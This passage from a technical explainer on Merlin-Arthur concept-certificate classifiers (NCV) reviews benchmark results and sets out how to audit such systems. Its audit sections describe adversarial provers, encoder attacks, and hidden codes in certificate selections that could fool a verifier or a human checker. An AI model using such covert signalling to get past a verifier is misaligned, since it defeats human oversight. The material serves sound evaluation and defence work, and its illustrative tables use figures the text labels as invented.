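| Arthur usually names the right class from Morgana's certificates | Morgana may be lowering her loss instead of raising it | Check the sign of her update |
| Soundness stays at 100% while Morgana's scores grow without limit or stop changing | Morgana's network has diverged | Restart her, or search for misleading selections image by image |
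| Arthur does well on soft certificates and badly on hard ones | The provers rely on altered values or on concepts that the hard mask removes | Keep scores between zero and one, or raise the L1 penalty |
| Results differ widely between random seeds | The game is unstable at this mask size | Allow more concepts, and keep the best version from several runs |

The evidence for these remedies varies. Wäldchen and colleagues found that larger masks were more stable. They also suggested the penalty for unequal completeness but didn't test it. The advice on signs and soft scores follows from the formulas.

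A builder can apply the theorem to the saved version with the best completeness and soundness, but the figures for that version are slightly too good if they come from the same images used to choose it. In their census experiments, Wäldchen and colleagues chose the pretrained Arthur by its accuracy on the test data. It is safer to choose a version using validation images and then measure it once on images not used for training or selection.

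## Reading the benchmark results

Turan and colleagues tested NCV on five datasets and compared it with image networks, concept bottleneck models and the same game played on pixels. NCV's scores are mostly high, but the other models often differ from it in several ways, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the game helped.

### The five datasets

| Dataset | Images | Classes | What determines the class |
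|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 13,500 rendered scenes | 3 | Properties of two objects |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 31,500 rendered scenes | 7 | Properties of objects and, for some classes, their positions |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | The main subject |
| ImageNet-1k | Over 1.2 million photographs, usually resized to 224 × 224 pixels | 1,000 | The main subject |
| COCOLogic | Photographs from COCO, a collection with annotated objects | 10 | A logical rule about the objects |

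CLEVR-Hans and COCOLogic test whether a classifier can combine concepts. In CLEVR-Hans, Stammer and colleagues allowed a scene to contain some of the objects from another class's rule, but never all of them. For example, a large blue sphere isn't enough to identify the third class of CLEVR-Hans3, which also requires a small yellow sphere. The rules in COCOLogic use "and", "or", "not" and counting, and every photograph satisfies exactly one of them.

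For the main comparison, Turan and colleagues used versions of CLEVR-Hans without the planted shortcuts.

### The main results

All figures are percentages. For the two games, the table gives completeness before the slash and soundness after it. The other models have no provers, so the table gives only their ordinary accuracy.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | COCOLogic |
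|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97.87 | 98.71 | 81.45 | 76.01 | 65.80 |
| Linear CBM | 95.44 | 89.12 | 75.42 | 68.59 | 58.84 |
| Nonlinear CBM | 98.13 | 97.83 | 79.29 | 69.02 | 70.09 |
| Game on pixels | 96.59 / 99.99 | 97.61 / 99.88 | 15.27 / 96.31 | 35.06 / 99.65 | 42.57 / 97.70 |
| NCV | 98.92 / 100.00 | 97.89 / 100.00 | 83.32 / 99.99 | 67.04 / 99.94 | 75.42 / 97.87 |

The ResNets are standard image networks, with 18 layers for CLEVR-Hans and 50 for photographs. Turan and colleagues averaged their results over 20 training runs for CLEVR-Hans and 10 for photographs.

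The cleanest comparison is on CLEVR-Hans, where NCV and both bottleneck models use the same codes from Neural Concept Binder. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one adds 2.7 points on three classes and 8.7 on seven. The game adds another 0.8 points on three classes and 0.1 on seven. The 0.8-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but it may not be due to the provers, because Arthur had the same scores as the nonlinear model before the game and then trained for up to 50 more passes through the data. A control run with the extra training but no provers would show whether the provers or the training helped.

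The pixel-based game performs almost as well as NCV on CLEVR-Hans, so the main benefit of concepts there is that people can read them. The pixel masks often cover whole objects or irrelevant background.

The pixel-based game does badly on photographs. One reason is that Merlin can show only 32 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 of 50,176 on ImageNet. NCV also sends 32 values, but each is a CLIP score computed from the whole photograph, which can reveal far more about the subject than a single pixel. The comparison therefore shows that concepts make small certificates workable, but not how the pixel version would do with larger masks.

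### Why neither figure is enough alone

On ImageNet, the game on pixels is 99.65% sound, but Arthur fails to name the right class for 65 of every 100 photographs, even with Merlin's help. Turan and colleagues don't report how many of these failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions. The difference matters because a person can take over when Arthur abstains but may never notice a wrong answer.

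If Morgana were the best possible adversary, we could tell from the soundness error whether Arthur's failures with Merlin were mostly abstentions or wrong answers. Whenever Arthur names a wrong class from Merlin's certificate, Morgana could have sent the same certificate and won, so the soundness error would be at least as large as the share of wrong answers to Merlin. Her success rate of 0.35% would then mean that nearly all of Arthur's failures were abstentions. If she is weaker than the best possible adversary, they could be mostly wrong answers.

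NCV's ImageNet results, 67.04% completeness and 99.94% soundness, leave the same question open. Arthur fails on about 33% of images when given Merlin's certificate. His training counts every abstention on these certificates as a mistake, so a good part of the failures are probably wrong answers. If one in ten is a wrong answer, a Morgana who copied Merlin would reduce soundness to 96.7%. An auditor can count the wrong answers to Merlin's certificates without training anything. If they made up more than 0.06% of all test images, that would prove that the trained Morgana overlooks misleading selections.

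### What the encoder contributes and what the game costs

NCV beats the nonlinear bottleneck model by 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 5 points on COCOLogic. However, NCV takes dense CLIP similarities as input, while the bottleneck models use sparse SpLiCE codes, which discard part of the image vector. Arthur's score before the game helps to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the game, because at that stage Arthur is an ordinary nonlinear classifier that uses all 10,000 dense similarities.

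| Dataset | Nonlinear CBM, sparse codes | Arthur before the game, all dense scores | NCV, 32 dense scores | Difference between the encodings | Difference after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.29 | 85.96 | 83.32 | +6.67 | −2.64 |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.02 | 77.07 | 67.04 | +8.05 | −10.03 |
| COCOLogic | 70.09 | 81.39 | 75.42 | +11.30 | −5.97 |

The richer encoding accounts for all of NCV's lead over the nonlinear bottleneck model, and the game reduces that lead. The last column estimates how much the game lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, errors rise from 23 to 33 per hundred photographs.

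The estimated drop in score from the game assumes that the scores before and after it use the same measure and comparable images. Turan and colleagues call the scores before the game "accuracy" and don't say which images they used. If they used the same validation images to decide when to stop pretraining, those scores are slightly too high, and so is the estimated drop. For CLEVR-Hans, both scores come from test images, and the game did not lower the score.

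The COCOLogic estimate is the least reliable because NCV's score there is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of 90 images from a common class and 40% of 10 images from a rare class has an ordinary accuracy of 85% but a balanced accuracy of 65%. If Arthur's 81.39% is ordinary accuracy, the 6-point difference may be partly or wholly due to the different measures.

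Most of the drop in score seems to come from the small certificates, since completeness hardly changed when Morgana had no weight in Arthur's training. Even with 64 phrases, Arthur's ImageNet score is 8 points below his earlier one.

The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on the encoder. Turan and colleagues point out that NCV beats ResNet-50 by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100, but NCV uses CLIP, which had been trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures before NCV's training began. Arthur before the game is a fairer comparison, since it has the same advantage and is as opaque as ResNet-50, and it scores 2.6 points higher than NCV. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 leads NCV by 9 points.

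High accuracy also doesn't show that the concept names matter, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found with random directions. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained linear models on a 100-class version of ImageNet, some with random strings of letters as concepts and others with terms from Roman law. Both kinds of model were more than 85% accurate. Two linear layers in a row act as one, so these models were ordinary linear classifiers on the image vector. Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder to prevent this.

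The linear models in the main table avoid an exact collapse because SpLiCE weights aren't a linear function of the image vector. NCV avoids it because Merlin passes on only 32 scores. But Merlin receives all 10,000 scores and can probably compute the class from them whatever the phrases are. Training NCV on 10,000 random strings would show how much its results depend on meaningful names, but Turan and colleagues' published comparisons don't include such a run.

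### Other competing systems

The linear bottleneck model's COCOLogic score, 58.84% with a spread of 0.09, is identical to the one in an earlier paper, *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*. That paper reports it as test accuracy over five runs, so NCV's 16.6-point lead may be based on two different measures.

The earlier paper also contains a stronger competitor that is missing from NCV's table, an object-centric model that adds concept scores for individual objects and keeps a linear classifier. It reached 68.84%, higher than ResNet-50 and close to the nonlinear bottleneck model. Part of its advantage comes from an object detector trained on COCO, whose object categories also define the COCOLogic rules. With a general-purpose detector, it reached 62.42%.

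Turan and colleagues also compare NCV with Deep Concept Reasoning, which learns logical rules. Deep Concept Reasoning reached at most 51.76% on CIFAR-100 and 38.61% on COCOLogic, after a search over 36 combinations of settings for each dataset. However, it had to learn to predict CLIP's scores with an 18-layer network trained from scratch, while NCV received them directly from CLIP. Its low results may therefore reflect a weak image network more than any weakness of logical rules.

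Variational Information Pursuit instead asks one question at a time, using the answers so far to choose the next. On CIFAR-100, it reached about 60% after seeing seven patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Turan and colleagues stress that this isn't a controlled comparison, because patches and CLIP scores are different kinds of evidence.

Turan and colleagues presented an early version of NCV at a 2025 workshop and published the full paper at ICML 2026. All the NCV figures above come from their own experiments. A replication would be most useful if it reported abstentions separately and gave every model the same encoder.

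### The shortcut experiment

Turan and colleagues returned to the original CLEVR-Hans to test whether the game discourages shortcuts. Its three-class version ties the first class to grey cubes and the second to metal spheres in all but the test images. In the seven-class version, four classes have planted cues of this kind.

Turan and colleagues then made 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training and validation data clean (free of the planted cues). All three models take codes from Neural Concept Binder as input. The gap is validation accuracy with the shortcut minus test accuracy without it, in percentage points.

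| Clean data | Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | Gap | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Linear CBM | 95.65 | 90.54 | 5.11 | 90.37 | 85.27 | 5.10 |
| 0% | Nonlinear CBM | 98.70 | 95.04 | 3.66 | 98.09 | 90.69 | 7.40 |
| 0% | NCV | 99.44 | 94.21 | 5.23 | 98.38 | 92.23 | 6.15 |
| 1% | Linear CBM | 96.28 | 91.03 | 5.25 | 90.74 | 85.41 | 5.33 |
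| 1% | Nonlinear CBM | 99.10 | 94.84 | 4.26 | 98.17 | 92.65 | 5.52 |
| 1% | NCV | 99.37 | 97.11 | 2.26 | 98.19 | 94.68 | 3.51 |
| 5% | Linear CBM | 95.38 | 93.34 | 2.04 | 90.37 | 86.37 | 4.00 |
| 5% | Nonlinear CBM | 98.41 | 96.13 | 2.28 | 98.32 | 95.19 | 3.13 |
| 5% | NCV | 99.59 | 98.88 | 0.71 | 98.47 | 96.24 | 2.23 |
| 20% | Linear CBM | 95.67 | 93.46 | 2.21 | 89.93 | 87.21 | 2.72 |
| 20% | Nonlinear CBM | 99.15 | 98.09 | 1.06 | 98.21 | 97.00 | 1.21 |
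| 20% | NCV | 99.37 | 98.82 | 0.55 | 98.63 | 97.74 | 0.89 |

On CLEVR-Hans3 without clean data, the nonlinear bottleneck model reaches 95.04% test accuracy and NCV 94.21%, which contradicts the paper's summary that NCV has the highest accuracy in every setting. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs. On CLEVR-Hans7 without clean data, NCV leads by 1.5 points, so the game has no consistent benefit across the two datasets when clean data is unavailable.

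With some clean data, NCV does better than both bottleneck models on both datasets. On CLEVR-Hans3, 1% of clean data raises NCV's test accuracy by 2.9 points but doesn't help the nonlinear bottleneck model. At 5%, the nonlinear model makes more than three times as many test errors as NCV.

Test accuracy is a better guide than the gap, because a poor classifier can have a small gap. The linear model has the smallest gap on CLEVR-Hans7 without clean data, but it also has the lowest test accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide a shortcut that affects only one class. If all of NCV's test errors on CLEVR-Hans3 without clean data were in one of the three equally common classes, accuracy in that class would be only 83%.

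Anyone repeating the experiment should check how the paper counted the clean images. It gives 105, 525 and 2,100 for the three settings, which implies a total of 10,500 images, but the training sets that Stammer and colleagues describe have 9,000 and 21,000 images.

### Why Morgana cannot expose a perfect shortcut

Suppose the large cube is grey in every training image of the first class, and Arthur learns to accept the certificate "large grey cube, large cylinder". Morgana cannot fool him with this certificate, because no image outside the first class contains both a large cube and a large cylinder. The certificate therefore has a precision of 100%, and Arthur can be complete and sound even though he requires the cube to be grey.

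Morgana can also hide the colour and send only "large cube, large cylinder". This gives Arthur no incentive to accept cubes of other colours, since he can abstain and still count as sound. Revealing the shortcut requires showing him a large blue cube beside a large cylinder, which Morgana can't do because she can withhold "grey" but not change it to "blue".

Clean training images supply the missing examples. When the cube is blue, Merlin can't send "grey", and an Arthur that requires grey fails on completeness. The bottleneck models learn from the same images, so the images don't explain why NCV improves faster. Small certificates may help by leaving out irrelevant properties, or training against Morgana may make Arthur rely less on weak ones. Runs with the same certificates but no weight on Morgana would separate these explanations, but Turan and colleagues report them only for photographs.

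The encoder also seems to matter more than the game here. The image network that Stammer and colleagues trained on CLEVR-Hans3 had a gap of 29 points, compared with about 5 for the linear model on Neural Concept Binder codes. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

A person who already knows that a model relies on a shortcut can correct the model without clean images. Stammer and colleagues penalised their concept-based model whenever its explanation relied on "grey". Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. These figures imply that average accuracy on the other two classes fell from about 96% to 83%, which an auditor who checked only the first class would have missed.

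### Sample certificates

For CLEVR-Hans, Turan and colleagues illustrate the certificates with pictures of single objects, which the decoder redraws from the slots Merlin selected. These pictures are much easier to read than codes, but they may show properties that Merlin didn't select. If Merlin selects only the size and shape of a sphere and the decoder redraws the whole slot, the picture will also show the sphere's colour and material. A reader could then wrongly conclude that Arthur received "metal" as evidence. An accurate display would list the selected codes beside the picture.

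For photographs, the paper compares NCV with a linear bottleneck model on six ImageNet classes. It lists the five concepts that each selects most often across 32 test images. For four of the classes, the two lists overlap as follows:

| Class | In both lists | Only NCV | Only linear CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| cowboy hat | fedora, cowgirl | rodeo, southwestern, boots | cowboy, cowboys, hats |
| crate | crate, shipment | cardboard, logistics, wood | crates, pallet, wooden |
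| candle | candle, candles | advent, cover, yen | birthday, soothing, wei |
| slot machine | slots | bet, bingo, customizable, odds | casino, gained, jackpot, slot |

Most of the phrases clearly fit their class. Across the six classes, only 12 of NCV's 30 phrases also appear in the linear model's lists, although Turan and colleagues describe the two sets as largely overlapping. They chose classes for which both methods select meaningful concepts and acknowledge that the quality varies across the other classes.

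The lists also show only a small part of what Arthur receives. Each certificate contains 32 phrases, and the list for each photograph leaves out at least 27 of them. "Fedora" and "rodeo" appear in about 30 of the 32 certificates for cowboy hats, while many of the other phrases change from image to image.

The scores are missing too, and without them a phrase can be misleading. Merlin may have selected a concept because its score was low, so "yen" might be in the candle certificates because CLIP gives candle images a high score for it or an unusually low one. A high score doesn't prove that the named thing is in the picture either. "Boots" may score high for a photograph of a hat because cowboy hats and boots often appear together in captions.

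"Crate" and "candle" are themselves class names. Turan and colleagues defend keeping such names because the models receive only similarity scores and Merlin still has to choose an informative set of them. But CLIP can classify a photograph on its own by choosing the class name most similar to it, so a high score for "candle" is close to a classification by CLIP.

A builder could measure how much NCV depends on class names by removing them, their plurals and their close synonyms from the concepts, then retraining. If completeness barely changed, the remaining concepts would be enough for about the same accuracy. A large drop would mean that much of the accuracy came from CLIP's own recognition of the classes.

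Tapli and colleagues propose a quick check of a vocabulary before training, but it would not catch this problem. They standardise the CLIP scores, convert each image's scores into positive shares that add up to one, and compute the entropy of the shares. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out for each image, and they take this as a sign that the vocabulary is relevant. A vocabulary of only class names would probably do very well on this check, because usually only a few names fit any one image.

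## Auditing a finished classifier

An auditor who didn't train the system knows its completeness and soundness only from the builder's report. The builder measured them on one set of images and against one Morgana, and the images may have been easy for Arthur to classify, or that Morgana may have been bad at fooling him. Each of the audit's four steps can expose a fault, but none can prove that there are no others.

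| Step | A bad result proves | A good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack Arthur with new adversaries | Misleading certificates exist, and the reported soundness may be too high | Whether a stronger search would succeed, unless the auditor tried every selection |
| 2. Attack the encoder | A change to the picture can put false scores into a certificate | Changes that the auditor didn't try |
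| 3. Alter the scores and selections | Arthur relies on more than the named concepts state | Signals that survive the alteration |
| 4. Test people | Readers can't use the certificates, or trust them too much | Other readers and other tasks |

### What to ask for

The auditor needs the encoder, the concept list in its original order, Merlin, Arthur, the mask size and fresh images that the builder never used. Recomputing the encodings is safer than accepting stored ones, because anyone who can edit a stored encoding can change a score without changing the image. If the company only lets the auditor query Arthur, the auditor can still search for misleading certificates by trial and error. Training a new prover usually requires more access, because the prover learns from how small changes in a certificate affect Arthur's outputs.

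Fresh images also need labels, and in a field such as hiring there may be no agreed right answer. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using the classifier's own past decisions as the labels. Completeness is then 100% by definition wherever Arthur didn't abstain, and Morgana wins if she gets Arthur to decide the same case differently. This audit tests only whether the certificates support the decisions, so an employer who consistently rejected the best applicants could pass it.

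### Attacking Arthur again

The auditor freezes Arthur and looks for selections of an image's real scores that make him name a wrong class. Copying NCV's training objective for Morgana would be a mistake here. It rewards her for raising the total probability of all the wrong classes, which is a poor guide to winning when there are many of them. Suppose Arthur gives 0.2 to "don't know", 0.1 to the right class and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over 999 wrong classes. Morgana has done well by her objective, but Arthur abstains. A better target is

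max<sub>j ≠ y</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub> − max(*z*<sub>y</sub>, *z*<sub>⊥</sub>),

where *z* stands for Arthur's raw outputs, *y* for the right class and ⊥ for "don't know". This number is positive exactly when Arthur names a wrong class.

An auditor can train a new prover network against the frozen Arthur. On ImageNet, the whole game took Turan and colleagues about two and a half hours after pretraining, so there is time to train several provers with different designs and starting points. A trained prover is good at finding tricks that work on many images, but it may miss a selection that works on only one image.

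Direct search handles each image separately. A simple version starts from any certificate, tries every swap of a selected concept for an unselected one, keeps the best swap and repeats until Arthur errs or no swap helps. With 32 of 10,000 phrases selected, there are 32 × 9,968 = 318,976 swaps to try in each round. Each round is fast because a swap changes only two of Arthur's inputs and his network for photographs has just 512 hidden units. A round takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second. The search can still get stuck at a certificate that no single swap improves, so it needs many starting points.

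The optimiser that Wäldchen and colleagues use treats the mask as numbers between 0 and 1 with a limited total, adjusts them all at once instead of making single swaps, and finally keeps the largest *m*. They advise making Morgana at least as powerful as Merlin, for example with more iterations or starting points. For an auditor, the relevant Merlin is the one the company uses, which may have much more computing power.

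Only exhaustive search settles the matter, and whether it is possible depends on the mask size. The times below assume that the auditor can test a million certificates per second:

| Certificate | Selections per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 64 | 635,376 | 0.6 seconds |
| 6 of 64 | 75 million | 75 seconds |
| 12 of 64 | 3.3 trillion | 38 days |
| 32 of 10,000 | More than 10<sup>92</sup> | Far longer than the age of the universe |

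At this speed, an auditor could try every four-concept selection on 1,000 images in 11 minutes, and every six-concept selection in 21 hours. The main CLEVR-Hans results use 12 concepts, which is too many to check this way. Completeness on CLEVR-Hans3 is only 0.8 points lower with six concepts than with 12, so a builder who expects an audit has good reason to use the smaller certificate. Soundness would then hold against every possible Morgana on the tested images.

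The small version can also measure how well the other attacks work. For example, if exhaustive search finds 40 images on which some four-concept selection fools Arthur, and the swap search finds 34 of them, the swap search has a hit rate of 85%. It may do worse on larger certificates. An auditor can also test an attack on an Arthur trained with no weight on Morgana. On ImageNet, the original Morgana could fool such an Arthur about nine times out of ten, so a new attack that rarely does so probably has a bug.

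The auditor should count an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If three attacks fool Arthur on 12, 9 and 20 of 2,000 images, and 31 different images are affected in total, soundness is at most 98.45%. Counting only the 20 failures from the most successful attack would give an upper bound of 99%.

Even exhaustive search can't detect a code like the one with fish and fruit, where Arthur resists Morgana on nearly every image although the certificates are uninformative. Exhaustive search makes the relative success rate α at least 1, but κ stays unknown. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) examines the conjecture by Wäldchen and colleagues that such codes are hard to find. It proves some hardness results, but only for the worst case, which may be a specially built dataset. A code could still be easy to find on the dataset under audit, and the paper cautions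 that deceptive selection remains possible.

### How many images a claim needs

Suppose Arthur fails on a share *p* of all images. The chance that *n* randomly drawn images include no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If an auditor sees no failures in *n* images, the true failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

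| Claimed soundness | Images needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.94% (NCV on ImageNet) | 5,000 |
| 99.99% (NCV on CIFAR-100) | 30,000 |

CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test photographs, so even a perfect result on all of them would support a figure no higher than 99.97%. No finite test can establish that the 100% reported for CLEVR-Hans holds for new images.

These numbers are minimums. A classifier whose true soundness is exactly 99.94% will fail on about three of 5,000 images, so it would usually miss the target. The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 10.5 with five. With 30 failures in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the auditor could say the failure rate is below about 0.08%.

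The rule covers only the attack that the auditor ran. If that attack finds only 85% of the images on which Arthur is vulnerable, the upper limit on the proportion of vulnerable images rises to 3/(0.85*n*), or about 3.5/*n*. The images must also be a random sample of those the classifier will be used on. Ten frames from one video provide much less evidence than ten separate photographs.

An auditor needs far fewer images to estimate an average over classes than to make a claim about every class. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, and a class with no failures among its 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. If the claim must hold for all 1,000 classes at once, the auditor has to allow for an unlucky sample in any of them, which raises the upper limit on each class's failure rate to 18%.

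A test designed for a fixed sample also loses its error guarantee if the reviewer may stop at any time, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They use e-processes, which keep the guarantee. In the simplest e-process for this case, the auditor starts at 1, multiplies by 1/(1 − *p*) for each image on which Arthur holds firm, and resets the total to zero at the first failure. If the true failure rate is *p* or more, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. It reaches 20 after about 3/*p* images without a failure, so the sample size is the same as before. Stopping at the first failure therefore does no harm, but the auditor loses the guarantee by continuing after a failure until the percentage looks good.

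### Attacking the encoder

In the running example, the encoder gives "large cube" a score of 0.03. If someone alters a few pixels and the score jumps to 0.95, Merlin may select that concept and Arthur may name the class that fits a large cube, even though every player has done its job. Morgana cannot expose this weakness because she can only hide scores, not falsify them, so measured soundness would be the same for a robust encoder and a fragile one.

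Ordinary damage to an image can change its highest-scoring concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three concept models built on CLIP on images with ten kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and missing pixels. Two of the models score phrases by how well they match the image, much as NCV does. At the harshest level on ImageNet, the image vectors kept much of their direction, with an average cosine of 0.72 to the clean versions. Yet for these two models, the top concept changed in 82–83% of images, and on average fewer than two of the top five concepts remained. Their accuracy fell from 72–75% to 32–35%.

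The models rescale each concept score by its usual spread, which can magnify small shifts. Turan and colleagues describe no such step for NCV, so the figures may not apply to it. But NCV's players never train on corrupted images, so nobody knows whether Arthur would abstain on the altered scores or answer confidently.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues also tested a defence that needs little compute. They measured how much each concept's score changes under corruption, dropped the least stable concepts and retrained the final layer. Under moderate corruption, this improved accuracy on birds by 1.8–9.5 points, but on ImageNet by only 0.7–1.3 points. Dropping the same number of concepts at random never helped. An auditor can compute the same stability measure without retraining anything and check how often unstable concepts appear in Merlin's certificates. The gains were modest, and a plain linear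 classifier on the CLIP vector was still more accurate than all three models on both clean and corrupted images.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), Sinha and colleagues designed attacks that erase concepts from a model's output or introduce new ones. They found that adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked images, was an effective defence. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether a concept layer makes a classifier more or less robust.

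Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, trace the disagreement to different kinds of attack. They used an image generator that let them change its input slightly and switch named concepts on or off. On generated bird pictures, the concept model resisted attacks on the generator's input better than a standard network did, but resisted attacks on the concepts less well. Since all the pictures were generated, the results provide little evidence about altered photographs.

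The same study measured randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Smoothing improved accuracy under both kinds of attack, and most under the strongest. It also comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes receive shares *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> of the votes, the answer can't change for any shift shorter than

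*R* = (σ/2) (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>)),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, *R* is 0.13. In practice the auditor has to use cautious estimates of the shares, because they come from a limited number of copies. Smoothing fits NCV awkwardly. With 1,000 noisy copies, Merlin could select 1,000 different certificates, and there would be no single list of concepts behind the decision for a person to read.

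Claims about defences need checking as carefully as claims about soundness. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, adds a training penalty to a linear concept model for 15 bird species. The smallest change in the concept scores that alters the predicted species reportedly grows from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy falls by up to 2.2%. But the model has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the classifier predicts different species for different birds, the smallest change that alters a prediction can't be larger than that. The 4,200 must come from how the paper calculates distance, and it isn't evidence of security.

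For NCV, the auditor should attack the whole chain from the pixels through Merlin to Arthur, using changes too small for a person to notice. It helps to record separately when the label changes, when Arthur abstains and when only the certificate changes, because a change in the certificate alone alters the stated reason for the decision without affecting accuracy.

### Looking for hidden signals

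A certificate can give Arthur information beyond what its concepts mean, through either the exact scores or the choice of concepts. Both have ample room for a message. Choosing 32 phrases out of 10,000 can carry about 307 bits, and naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10. Even choosing four codes out of 64 can carry 19 bits. The tests below are proposals, and Turan and colleagues don't report running them on NCV.

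To test the scores, the auditor keeps Merlin's selections and makes their values coarser, first by rounding them to a few levels and then by replacing them with "present" or "absent". For CLIP, the second step again requires a cut-off for each phrase. "Absent" needs its own value, such as −1, because Arthur already receives a zero for every concept that Merlin didn't select.

The loss of completeness can mislead if Arthur has never seen such inputs. A second Arthur, trained on the coarser certificates, helps to separate the causes. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

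| Values in the certificate | Original Arthur | Retrained Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 67% | 67% |
| Five levels | 61% | 66% |
| Present or absent | 31% | 58% |

Most of the original Arthur's 36-point loss comes from unfamiliar inputs, since retraining recovers 27 points. The remaining 9 points depend on finer information than whether each concept is present or absent. That information could be a legitimate difference of degree, such as how much of a fedora is visible, or it could be leakage. A small loss would be a good sign, but it wouldn't rule out a code in the pattern of "present" and "absent".

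The auditor can test the choice of concepts by transplanting selections between images. For example, the auditor can take the 32 phrases that Merlin selected for a school bus, look up their scores for a coffee mug, and give those scores to Arthur. If he answers "school bus" although the mug's scores for the bus-related phrases are low, he is responding to the selection rather than the scores. With 1,000 images, there are only 999,000 such transplants to try. Morgana could have made any of these selections, so a wrong answer also counts against soundness.

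A simpler classifier that predicts the label from Merlin's selections alone, without any scores, is less informative. It would do well whether Merlin used a code or honestly selected "hull" for boats and "beach" for islands. Transplants distinguish these cases better, provided the auditor looks at the images, because an island photograph with a boat in the background does contain a hull.

Arthur might also have learned to recognise whether Merlin or Morgana sent a certificate, in which case he would seem sound only against the original Morgana. The auditor can list the concepts that appear in Merlin's certificates for almost every class and force a new adversary to include them. If soundness falls sharply, Arthur was using those concepts to recognise Merlin.

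### Testing the people who read the certificates

The remaining question is whether a person can use a certificate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc model a human verifier who makes mistakes. Their analysis shows that each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, so a longer certificate isn't always safer. Suppose a reader checks each concept in a certificate against the photograph, is right 95% of the time, and makes mistakes independently. The chance of judging every concept correctly is 81% for four concepts and 19% for 32. Even at 99% accuracy per concept, it is only 72% for 32. Readers can tolerate a few mismatches, but then a false concept can pass.

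*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts on 100 people, half of whom saw the version with 32. Participants identified which concepts appeared in an image, and the explanation turned their answers into a score for each class. The researchers had planned to show everyone ten images, but cut this to five for the 32-concept version because the full set had become "too long and overwhelming". NCV's certificates for photographs also contain 32 concepts, and a reader must also interpret a similarity score for each. The study cost about $800, so most audits could afford a comparable test.

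People can do well when there are very few concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment with pictures of objects, such as cabs and cucumbers, that had the object's name printed underneath. Some models relied on the object and others on the caption, and 50 people had to say which one each model used. With heat maps, 52% were right, about what guessing would give, but almost everyone was right when shown scores for how much each concept mattered. There were only two possible answers, though, and the participants knew what they were looking for.

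Codes without names need a different test. De Santis and colleagues used one with 72 people in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025). Participants chose another image that fitted a concept, found the intruder among five images, and named a concept in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". An auditor could use the same tasks for the codes of Neural Concept Binder. People can find the intruder for different reasons, so the names are needed to show whether they see the same concept. In one of the study's examples, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat.

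Understanding a certificate may still not help people catch errors. The clearest warnings come from research on text. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2024 fact-checking study in which language models' explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. They also cite a 2021 study in which cognitive forcing (making people think for themselves before relying on the machine) reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Errors may be easier to catch with photographs, since people can often see what is in them, but an auditor shouldn't assume the same of x-rays.

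A direct test shows people images with Arthur's label, some right and some wrong, and asks whether they accept it. One group sees the label alone and another also sees the certificate. Suppose that two thirds of the labels are right, as on ImageNet, and that the groups respond as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Shown to people | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Errors among accepted labels |
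|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 85% | 50% | 23% |
| Label and certificate | 95% | 80% | 30% |

People in the second group accept more correct labels and might well say they prefer the certificates. But they are also worse at catching errors, and a larger share of the labels they accept is wrong. Counting only the correct labels they accept would hide this.

A third group should see certificates that Merlin selected for other images. If this group accepts as many labels as the second, people are responding to the presence of a certificate rather than its content. The auditor can repeat the comparison with shorter certificates. On ImageNet, cutting certificates from 32 phrases to four lowers completeness by 11 points, and only a test with people can show whether the shorter certificates help them catch enough additional errors to justify that loss.

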